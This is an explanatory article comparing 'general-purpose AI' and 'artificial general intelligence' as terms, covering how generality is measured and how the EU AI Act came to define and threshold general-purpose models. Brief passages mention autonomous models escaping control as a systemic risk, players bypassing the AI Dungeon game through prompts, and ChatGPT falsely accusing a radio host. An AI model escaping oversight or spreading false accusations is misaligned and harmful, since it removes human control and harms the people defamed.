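# General-purpose AI and artificial general intelligence: a policy category and a research goal

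## What the two terms mean

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many different kinds of task, such as summarising a contract, writing computer code and answering questions about a photograph. Such systems already exist, and the best known is the chatbot ChatGPT. Lawmakers and international bodies are the main users of the term, which appears in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, in the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. It is a goal of leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many safety researchers fear it. There is no generally accepted definition of AGI.

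### Narrow and general AI

Both terms arose in contrast to narrow AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that when the context changes slightly, people usually have to reprogram a narrow system before it works again. He adds that until very recently, every AI system in practical use was narrow.

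Goertzel contrasts narrow AI with AGI, whereas the glossary by Bengio and colleagues contrasts it with general-purpose AI. A chatbot can therefore be neither narrow AI nor AGI. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) treats AGI as a very strong kind of general-purpose AI. Its scale runs from narrow AI through general-purpose AI, which adapts to tasks outside its training, to "full" AGI, which performs roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously at expert level or better.

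The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is unclear. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a Google DeepMind table that lists AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to related jobs like predicting how proteins interact. AlphaFold 3's tasks are all in molecular biology, so how broad it is depends on how finely one divides those tasks.

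According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and it became the title of a 2007 book by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Their definition requires some self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was created. It does not compare the system with humans.

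Most later definitions compare the machine with people but differ on how much of human ability it must match. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law and AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including about twenty definitions of AGI. One requires AI that can solve "almost all tasks that humans can solve". Another requires only satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks, a standard that an ordinary chatbot plausibly meets. OpenAI's Charter uses economically valuable work as its measure. Superintelligence is defined more consistently, as AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

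### Models, systems and computing power

An AI model is the trained core of a product. Its developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it. Whenever the network makes an error, the training program adjusts the weights to make that error less likely. Bengio and colleagues describe a first stage, pre-training, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a later stage, post-training, that refines the model for particular uses. Developers build a system by adding other components to one or more models. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and content filters.

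The AI Act places its general-purpose duties mainly on models, which Article 3(63) defines by the wide range of distinct tasks they can competently perform. In practice, models can be hard to distinguish from systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models, many of which define a model merely as part of a system. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else belongs to the system. The distinction matters in one of their cases, in which Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. OpenAI added disclosures to the product and restored the service, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

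Burnell and colleagues argue that researchers measuring progress toward AGI should test the whole system, including its tools, because testing the model alone no longer shows how the product will perform. They concede that a model will then seem more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

Two related terms are "foundation model" and "frontier model". A foundation model is a broadly trained model that others can adapt to many tasks. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) traces this research term to Stanford in 2021. The term overlaps heavily with "general-purpose AI model". A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. LawAI found three ways to define the category: by comparison with existing models, by specific dangerous abilities, or by training compute. The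 first leaves a gap, because a dangerous model drops out of the category once other models overtake it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One proposed threshold for frontier models is 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. In the AI Act, it also helps identify models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues instead use the phrase for harms that follow from the spread of AI through society.

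### Breadth and skill

A system's generality is how many different kinds of task it can do, and its capability level is how well it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies 317 by 913 more quickly and reliably than almost anyone, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic. The first large language models, which learned from huge collections of text, could attempt translation, summaries, trivia, verse and simple code, but did most of these worse than a competent adult. The multiplication example comes from *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), which uses it to question whether AI should be measured against humans. The paper argues that since most people cannot do the multiplication, an AI built to be exactly human-level could not do it either.

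Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, first published in 2023, arranges the two dimensions in a grid. The columns separate narrow from general systems. The rows rank performance against skilled adults, with "competent" at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" above everyone. The bottom row is for software that is not AI, such as a calculator. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, and a system that was both superhuman and general would be artificial superintelligence. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the row below competent. AI has improved a great deal since then.

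Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that two columns are too few. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, they replace the choice between narrow and general with five degrees of generality, the highest of which covers every human cognitive task in every domain. More columns still leave open how to count tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, avoid counting them. They sort test questions by difficulty $h$ and plot $\psi_j(h)$, the share that agent $j$ answers correctly at each difficulty. Capability is the area under that curve:

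$$\Psi_j = \int_0^\infty \psi_j(h)\,dh$$

Generality is how sharply the curve falls. An agent that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it is perfectly general, even if that difficulty is low.

In the worked example, two agents each answer 15 of 24 questions correctly, across four subjects. One agent fails every question in one subject, even the easy ones. The other is consistently good on easy questions and does much worse on harder ones, so it is the more general of the two. A naive check of how evenly each agent scores from task to task would have picked the first agent instead. The method suits machines because it needs no comparison with people. However, it does need a scale of difficulty, and if researchers base that scale on what people find hard, the measure depends on a human standard again.

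When regulators call a model general-purpose, they are mostly describing its breadth. The category requires little skill, and a model can become far more capable and still belong to it. As Burnell and colleagues stress, AGI requires a great deal of both breadth and skill, so anyone who uses the term has to say where the threshold is.

### What a definition is for

LawAI recommends choosing a definition of advanced AI according to its purpose, rather than looking for a single correct one. People building a technology need a term that sets the aims and boundaries of their field. People studying its effects need one that describes what it does to an economy or a society. People who want to regulate it need a boundary that a company or a court can apply, preferably before the product is on sale.

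AGI began as a term among AI developers, while general-purpose AI is a term regulators use. Neither is especially useful for studying social effects, because each describes a kind of machine, and a machine's impact also depends on who adopts it and how. The division between developers' and regulators' terms is not fixed. Laboratories say AGI is their goal, and LawAI sees some democratic value in policymakers using the term, since the public can then debate whether it wants to pursue that goal. For the text of a law, LawAI leans toward "general-purpose AI system" and "foundation model", which already have real examples and set no upper limit on capability.

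A badly chosen legal term can do lasting damage. A law's definition usually stands in for what the lawmaker cares about, but it may not match, either because the lawmaker misjudged the technology or because the technology changed. LawAI calls this "governance misspecification". One of its examples is the Outer Space Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry them through space without technically entering orbit.

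Its example from computing is closer to AI. To keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programmes, the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers, which it defined by speed. LawAI places the original limit under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, but *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) dates it to 1992, four years before the agreement. In 1992 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to export any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, and by 2002 the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000, nearly a thousand times the original. Most new desktop computers sold in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1992 rule would have required a licence to export an ordinary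 office PC. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that users in China were getting around the limit by linking weaker machines together to match the power of a stronger one.

Training compute is the same sort of proxy, and LawAI warns that it may not track the abilities that worry lawmakers. A count of training operations leaves out the computing a model does when someone uses it, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from extending that computing and from post-training. AGI has a different weakness as a legal term. It has no agreed numerical threshold, so a company could not tell in advance whether a duty tied to AGI applied to it.

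Researchers and policymakers also tend to define AI differently. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) sorted definitions of AI by whether they describe a machine that resembles people or one that performs a specified task well. Only 18 AI researchers wrote their own definition, and 72% of them took the second, functional approach. In a second survey of 86 researchers, about 65% chose functional definitions from a list. The team then read 40 policy documents by governments, companies and non-governmental organisations. Fifteen did not define AI, and 57% of the definitions in the rest compared AI to human thought or behaviour. The word "human" occurred in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' own. Krafft and colleagues worried that human-like definitions would lead regulators to focus on hypothetical future machines rather than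 systems already in use, such as licence-plate readers.

General-purpose AI and AGI reverse the pattern found in 2019. The regulators' term, general-purpose AI, is functional and covers products on the market, while AGI, which comes from research, measures machines against people. The 2019 finding concerned definitions of AI as a whole, so it is a poor guide to who favours which of these two terms.

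### Similar names

Economists call electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer general-purpose technologies because each spread through most of the economy and changed it. Many expect AI to become one too. That judgement is about the whole technology's effects over decades and does not depend on how many tasks any single model can do. Writers on the AI Act use the abbreviation GPAI for general-purpose AI, but it also stands for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that began in 2020 and now works through the OECD.

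| | General-purpose AI | Artificial general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | EU lawmaking in the early 2020s | Gubrud's paper of 1997; coined again by Legg in 2001 |
| Main users | Legislators, regulators, international bodies | AI laboratories, safety researchers |
| Object | Models, and the systems built on them | A system with at least a person's cognitive range |
| Test | Breadth of tasks, often with training compute as a proxy | Comparison with people; no agreed test |
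| Time horizon | The present | The future, though some hold that it has arrived |

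## The regulators' case: why the EU defined AI by its generality

The European Commission modelled its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act on European product-safety law, which ties a product's safety requirements to its intended purpose. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) illustrates this principle with geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that builders use to drain or reinforce ground. Manufacturers must meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams.

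The Commission applied the same principle to AI. It placed the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market. Whether a system was high-risk depended largely on whether its provider intended it for a listed use, such as examining asylum applications. The intended purpose also shaped the duties. A provider had to test a system only as far as its purpose required, and had to choose training data that suited the people on whom customers would use it. This works for a program that ranks job applicants, because the developer knows its purpose and can check it for bias against particular groups.

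### Models without a purpose

This approach works badly for a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions, though OpenAI had not built it specifically for any of these tasks. Boine and Rolnick argue that the Commission had settled its approach in a White Paper of February 2020, when public debate centred on statistical tools such as COMPAS, which American courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Researchers later got a large language model to reproduce COMPAS's scores, so a general model could do one of the jobs that had worried the Commission, although nobody had designed it to.

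If the developer of a general-purpose model named no high-risk use, the high-risk duties did not apply. They did apply if a customer then put the model to a high-risk use, but Boine and Rolnick argued that nobody could fulfil them. The developer had to identify risks and design them out without knowing which of countless uses customers would choose. The customer knew the use but had not trained the model. To comply, it would have needed the training data, to check whether they represented the people affected, and enough technical information to write the required documentation. It would usually also have had to fine-tune the model (train it further for the particular job). Boine and Rolnick expected most customers in the high-risk areas to be local public bodies, such as schools, courts and emergency services, which rarely have the staff or money for this. They predicted that many would ignore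 the law or avoid the models altogether.

The proposal defined "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, which could be a general one. But every use on the high-risk list was specific, so a general purpose matched none of them.

The regulators' case is that a duty should fall on someone who can carry it out, and that for a model with many uses, only the developer can carry out some of the duties. The law therefore needs a category for such models, and their common feature is the number of different things they can do. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, a post on the OECD's AI website, says that otherwise responsibility for safety would belong to nobody, or to parties unable to meet it.

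### From system to model

The Council, which represents national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament can both amend a Commission proposal. Each adopts its own version, and the two then negotiate a common text. Member states take six-month turns holding the Council presidency, and the country holding it prepares the Council's drafts.

Slovenia produced the first draft to mention general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) treated general-purpose AI systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one did not by itself trigger any requirement. Anyone who put such a system to a high-risk use legally became its provider and took on the provider's duties. This formalized the gap and placed the whole burden on customers, who were the least able to bear it.

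France reversed the approach in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) applied most of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance and technical documentation, to any general-purpose AI system that someone might use in a high-risk way. To make the old rules fit, it required references to "intended purpose" to be read as references to possible use. This settled who was responsible, but left developers with the problem that Boine and Rolnick describe, because a language model has too many possible uses to test.

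The French draft also exempted a provider from the new duties if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Boine and Rolnick nevertheless thought companies could simply have written the exclusion into their terms of use, because the list of high-risk uses was short and specific.

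The Council adopted its final position on 6 December 2022. It kept the principle that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI, but left the details to a later implementing act (a set of detailed rules under the main law). That act would follow a consultation and an impact assessment, according to the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022). OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, after the governments had settled the wording.

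Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so it still had time to react. In June 2023 it moved the duties from the finished system to the model inside it. It borrowed the researchers' term "foundation model" and defined it as a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, document the model and register it in an EU database. Parliament's reason, as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), was that other developers could build a single foundation model into "countless downstream" systems.

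Parliament also defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that people could use in a wide range of applications for which its makers had not specifically designed it. The Council's definition had instead depended on whether the provider intended the system to perform generally applicable functions. This was a weakness, since a company could dispute what it had intended. Parliament's definition came closer to the original problem, which was that customers could find uses the developer had never considered.

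*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts that several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's approach during the difficult negotiations of autumn 2023. In late November, the Council presidency circulated a compromise, the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). The proposal noted that the two institutions had regulated different points in the supply chain but seemed to have the same concerns. It combined Parliament's focus on models with the Council's term "general-purpose" to set rules for the "general-purpose AI model", and it called the result "technology-neutral". The new term describes what the finished model can do, whereas "foundation model" describes a way of building AI by training on broad data and then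 adapting the result.

Negotiators agreed on the Act on 8 December 2023, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. Article 3(63), quoted in full in *General-purpose AI models* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into a variety of other systems. The article mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, in which a model learns by predicting parts of that data, only as an example. The developer's intention doesn't matter. *Recital 99* of the Act's explanatory preamble, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives large generative models as the typical case. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release.

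Gstrein and colleagues see the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, because lawmakers set binding definitions and principles before the market had settled. The drafting history of the rules on general-purpose AI only partly supports this view. Governments had begun debating the category a year before ChatGPT, but the Commission had overlooked GPT-3, and Parliament wrote its rules for models after ChatGPT had become a mass product.

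### What counts as a distinct task

While the drafts were changing, outside researchers proposed other definitions. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) collects the Council's definition and five alternatives, three of which take quite different approaches. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and colleagues defined the category by what a system can do beyond its training. Alex Engler and Andrea Renda, writing for the Brussels think tank CEPS, defined it by how developers build the system. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted an official test.

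| Proposal | What makes a system general-purpose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Council, 2022 | The provider intends it for generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, pattern detection or translation | Includes software that does only one thing |
| Gutierrez and colleagues, 2022 | It can do, or learn to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some outside its specific training | Requires a way to tell one task from another |
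| Engler and Renda, 2022 | Training on especially large datasets lets it do many tasks and adapt easily to more specific ones | Could miss a general model trained on less data |
| Moës, 2022 | It passes a set score on an EU test of generality or, until such a test exists, can foreseeably do about ten tasks on an official list | Neither the test nor the list existed |

The Council's wording, which gave "pattern detection" as an example of a generally applicable function, attracted the most criticism. Uuk and colleagues warned that it might cover even linear regression, the method of drawing the straight line that best fits a set of points. A teacher who has plotted the heights and weights of twenty pupils can use such a line to estimate a new pupil's weight from her height. The method needs no computer, yet it detects patterns, and people use it in medicine, finance and farming.

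The Council had narrowed its definition of AI to exclude simpler software, but this did not clearly solve the problem because the definition still included machine learning, which overlaps with statistics. Regression, for example, belongs to both. The final Act deals with the objection better, at least for the general-purpose category, because it requires a wide range of distinct tasks. Regression is useful in many industries but does the same task in each, so it does not qualify. The same reasoning excludes a speech recogniser, which the Council had included by name.

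The move from systems to models also made clear that a bundle of narrow programs is not a general-purpose AI system. A voice assistant, for example, may combine one program that sets alarms, another that plays music and a third that reads the weather forecast. The OECD post distinguishes this kind of generality from the ability to do tasks outside a system's specific training. The final text requires a general-purpose AI system to contain a general-purpose AI model, which such a bundle lacks, however many features it has.

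Companies had already found the Council's wording hard to apply. In a 2022 survey of European start-ups, which Uuk and colleagues cite, 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft definition and another 13% were unsure. A court might have disagreed with many of them. But the rules were meant for an unusual kind of AI, so it was a problem that nearly half of the start-ups thought the rules applied to their own product.

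Most of the rival definitions depended on counting tasks or something similar, but none included a method for doing so. Uuk and colleagues therefore examined four tests that a regulator might use.

A regulator could define generality by quantity, using a list of tasks and a minimum number that a system must be able to do. The result would depend heavily on the list. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements, which it also groups into some 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. O\*NET treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate tasks, so a system that does one thing could be counted as doing two. Someone would also have to update the list as new kinds of work appear, and a developer could keep its product just below the minimum.

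**Performance.** Counting tasks alone includes systems that can attempt a task but not do it properly. A simple autocomplete program can in theory finish a complex report, though the result will be poor. A regulator could instead require a satisfactory score on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. It would then have to choose the benchmarks and set the score for each task. Developers who wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to make their systems look worse than they are.

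The **adaptability** test measures how easily a system takes on a new task. A face-recognition program cannot learn to classify birds from a written instruction, while a large language model can often do a new job from a few examples or none. Uuk and colleagues cite *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found prompts that let them bypass the game and use GPT-3's other abilities. This shows that a narrow product label is weak evidence of a narrow system. The test's weakness is that some systems without a fixed purpose do not adapt in this way, and a very capable future system might need little adaptation because it could already do most tasks.

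Some abilities emerge only when developers make a model larger or train it on more data. A model may fail at a task, while one with the same design and a hundred times as many parameters succeeds. Uuk and colleagues considered this good evidence of generality, because nobody can confine a system to fixed tasks without knowing what it can do. But regulators cannot reliably identify emergent abilities in advance. In 2023, most of the evidence came from language models, so the absence of emergence proved little about other systems.

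They recommended setting a threshold for each of the four tests and treating a system as general-purpose if it passed any of them. A company could then avoid the classification only by keeping its system below all four thresholds. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who compared the institutions' drafts, also favoured basing the definition on general capabilities, as measured by standardised evaluations.

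The final Act adopted the vocabulary of this debate but not its measurements. Its definition requires a model to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" "competently", but it doesn't list the tasks or set a minimum number or standard of performance. Gstrein and colleagues suspect that this flexibility helped lawmakers agree, and note that the definition will need further interpretation. A vague definition stays usable for longer than a list of tasks from 2023 would, but a developer near the boundary cannot tell from the definition alone whether it is covered, which was the start-ups' complaint.

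### Leaving people out of the comparison

The EU did not always distinguish general-purpose AI from AGI. In March 2023, *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), a briefing from Parliament's research service, divided AI into narrow AI and AGI and described general-purpose AI as "a new wave of AGI technologies". By AGI, Madiega meant machines designed to do a wide range of intelligent tasks, think abstractly and adapt to new situations, but he did not require them to match people. He also gave image and speech recognition as examples of narrow AI, though the Council had used both as examples of general-purpose AI less than four months earlier.

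Computer scientists had also conflated general-purpose AI with artificial general intelligence. Boine and Rolnick note that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had used "general-purpose AI" to mean AI with human-level ability at most tasks. They insist that the term in the AI Act refers to systems without an intended purpose. They add that a threshold of general capability cannot define it, because capability and breadth do not always go together.

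The most immediate practical advantage of leaving the comparison with people out of the definition was that the law could apply to products already on sale. If the duties had applied only to AI with human-level ability, OpenAI could have argued in 2023 that ChatGPT fell short, and regulators would have had to settle a dispute about the nature of intelligence before they could request documents.

Ideas of intelligence also shift as machines improve. Boine and Rolnick describe how people name something that only an intelligent machine could do, such as beating a person at chess, then decide that it never required intelligence once a machine does it. A legal threshold based on human intelligence would be open to the same revision, and companies would have a financial reason to encourage it. A definition based on the range of tasks a system can perform does not shift in this way, and it has no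 upper limit.

A model also doesn't need human-level ability to cause harm. Boine and Rolnick's examples include ChatGPT falsely accusing an American radio host of embezzlement and translating gender-neutral pronouns as "he" for doctors and "she" for nurses. Even a fairly weak model can produce such factual errors and stereotypes, and it can do so in front of millions of users.

Even in the Act's stricter tier, for models with systemic risk, lawmakers chose to compare models with each other rather than with humans. The November 2023 compromise defined "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, a comparison regulators can make by testing models side by side.

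The definition still leaves room for comparison with people, because it requires a model to perform tasks "competently" without setting a standard for competence. If a company argued that its model translates and writes code too badly to count, a court would probably ask whether the results were good enough for someone to use, and might well compare them with a person's work. That would still be easier than deciding whether a machine equals people across most cognitive work, because the court could judge one task at a time.

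### Regulating models or uses

A more fundamental objection is that the law should not regulate models at all. A model does no harm until someone uses it, and the risk depends on the use. The same model can write a birthday invitation or help decide an asylum claim. The firm that builds the asylum product knows who will use it, can add checks and can keep an official in charge of the decision. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn that the product exists.

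Scholars disagreed during the negotiations about how the Act should treat general-purpose AI. According to Madiega, Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer wanted it to concentrate on specific high-risk applications. Engler and Renda preferred voluntary commitments for the developers of general-purpose systems and a clearer division of responsibility along the supply chain. They also wanted the Act to discourage developers from offering access to their systems for high-risk uses. Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos instead proposed a separate risk category for general-purpose AI, with duties suited to it.

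One reason to regulate models is that the developer chose the training data and ran the training, and a customer who has only paid for access cannot inspect either. Another is efficiency. Gstrein and colleagues report an argument by Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser, that early testing and documentation would catch problems such as language bias whatever the final product. If a thousand firms build on one model, its developer can correct a fault once, but if the developer doesn't, each firm has to find the fault itself, and most will not.

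The remaining argument is that no list of uses can cover some harms. The European Commission's examples of systemic risk include lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons and problems in controlling autonomous models. Rules about uses bind the user, and a person building a chemical weapon will not comply with a requirement to assess risks. If an autonomous model escapes control, the harm may not stem from any user's purpose. To reduce such risks before harm occurs, the law has to regulate the developer.

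The objection is therefore strong for ordinary high-risk uses, where the risk depends almost entirely on context, and weak for harms that arise from the model's abilities. The Act's high-risk rules still depend on how a system is used, while model developers have separate duties, including giving information to the firms that build on their models. According to the recitals on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the model rules still apply after a firm builds the model into its own product. This is a better fit than the Council's 2022 drafts, which would have applied the rules for asylum software and exam-marking systems to a model that might never be used for either purpose.

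Intended purpose has therefore kept much of its importance. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, Savova, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, observes that the Act's "whole philosophy is based on use cases". She reports that experienced corporate customers already study which uses a provider permits before they sign a licence. She adds that the Act contains very little about the contract between provider and customer.

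## How the EU decides which models are covered

Article 3(63) of the AI Act does not specify how many tasks make up "a wide range", or how well a model must do them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly address this with a compute threshold that developers can calculate. Under the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, images or video. The Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the stricter tier for systemic risk.

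### The wording of Article 3(63)

The definition applies to "an AI model", which lawmakers distinguished from AI systems for legal certainty, according to *Recital 97*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The definition mentions self-supervised training only as an example, so models trained with other methods can also qualify. The recital lists unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabeled data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. A developer therefore cannot take a model out of the category by changing how it is trained.

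The definition mainly requires a model to have "significant generality" and be able to do many different tasks competently. As a rule of thumb, Recital 98 says a model should meet both conditions if it has at least a billion parameters (also called weights) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. For contrast, the Bundesnetzagentur describes a model that only identifies faulty components on a production line.

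The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A company may offer a model as a download, as a physical copy or through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to a model on the company's own computers. The guidelines also list website chatbots and mobile apps. The definition applies whether or not customers pay. It must also be possible to integrate the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", a requirement that a model capable of many tasks probably meets.

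Besides the exception for research and prototyping before release, Recital 97 exempts a company from the model duties when it uses its own model only internally, as long as that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so it is unclear whether a very capable unreleased model would be exempt.

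The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American developer that wants to stay outside the rules has to clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a European firm still builds the model into a product for sale in the EU, that firm counts as the model's provider under the guidelines.

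### The 10^23 test

The Commission concluded that it could not precisely list the abilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose, because the models and their uses vary too much. It also wanted a test that the many developers who must classify their own models could apply easily, so it chose training compute. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a single threshold accounts for both. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and may add benchmarks later.

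The test has a second part, based on output, because compute alone would have brought in large models of every sort, including weather simulators. The model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text. The Commission gave priority to language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and because the Commission considers it the most versatile kind of output. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range of uses, but the Commission included them because they can produce a wide variety of pictures.

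The draft for public consultation had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission based the figure on the compute typically used to train a model with about a billion parameters, the size in Recital 98. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained several models in the Commission's original sample with less than 10^23 FLOP, purely for research. The Commission decided that these models did not represent the ones the Act should cover, so it raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP.

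The final sample contains eight unnamed models, and the threshold matches Recital 98 only loosely. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold. Under Recital 98, parameter count alone would suggest the opposite result for each. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so in practice the compute figure matters more than the recital.

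When the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it, according to the technology news site The Stack. Some of these may fall outside the category, because the test is only an indication and a model's actual abilities can override it.

A model can exceed the compute threshold and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. The Commission's examples include an image upscaler and a program that generates music from written prompts and lyrics, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. Another is a sound-effects generator that can also speak, but whose speech loses consistency during a short conversation. This last example gives some idea of what "competently" means. A chess program trained with the same amount of compute fails the output part of the test, so its narrowness doesn't need to be assessed.

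A model below 10^23 FLOP can also be general-purpose, in exceptional cases, if it has the generality and range of abilities that Article 3(63) requires. The guidelines give no example, but a plausible one is a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one. A developer just below the threshold therefore still has to consider what its model can do, and faces the same vagueness that start-ups complained about in 2022.

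### The tier for systemic risk

Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the stricter tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which are judged by comparison with the most advanced models. Lawmakers kept this comparison from the 2023 compromise. Under the Commission's reading, the standard rises as the best models improve, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 might not qualify if its developer released it in 2027 instead.

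Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through the products that firms build on the model. The European Commission's online summary of its guidelines lists loss of control over a model among these risks.

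Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this figure through a delegated act, which lets it adjust parts of a law without passing a new one. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

The two thresholds count compute differently. For the 10^23 threshold, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to adjusting the model's parameters. For 10^25, it counts all the compute that adds to the model's abilities, including generating private synthetic data (training material that an AI produces). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and generating synthetic data that anyone can access. If it trains a small model to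 imitate a larger "parent" model, a technique called distillation, it can also leave out the compute used to train the parent.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. A notification can therefore arrive months before the model exists. It must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. The estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%.

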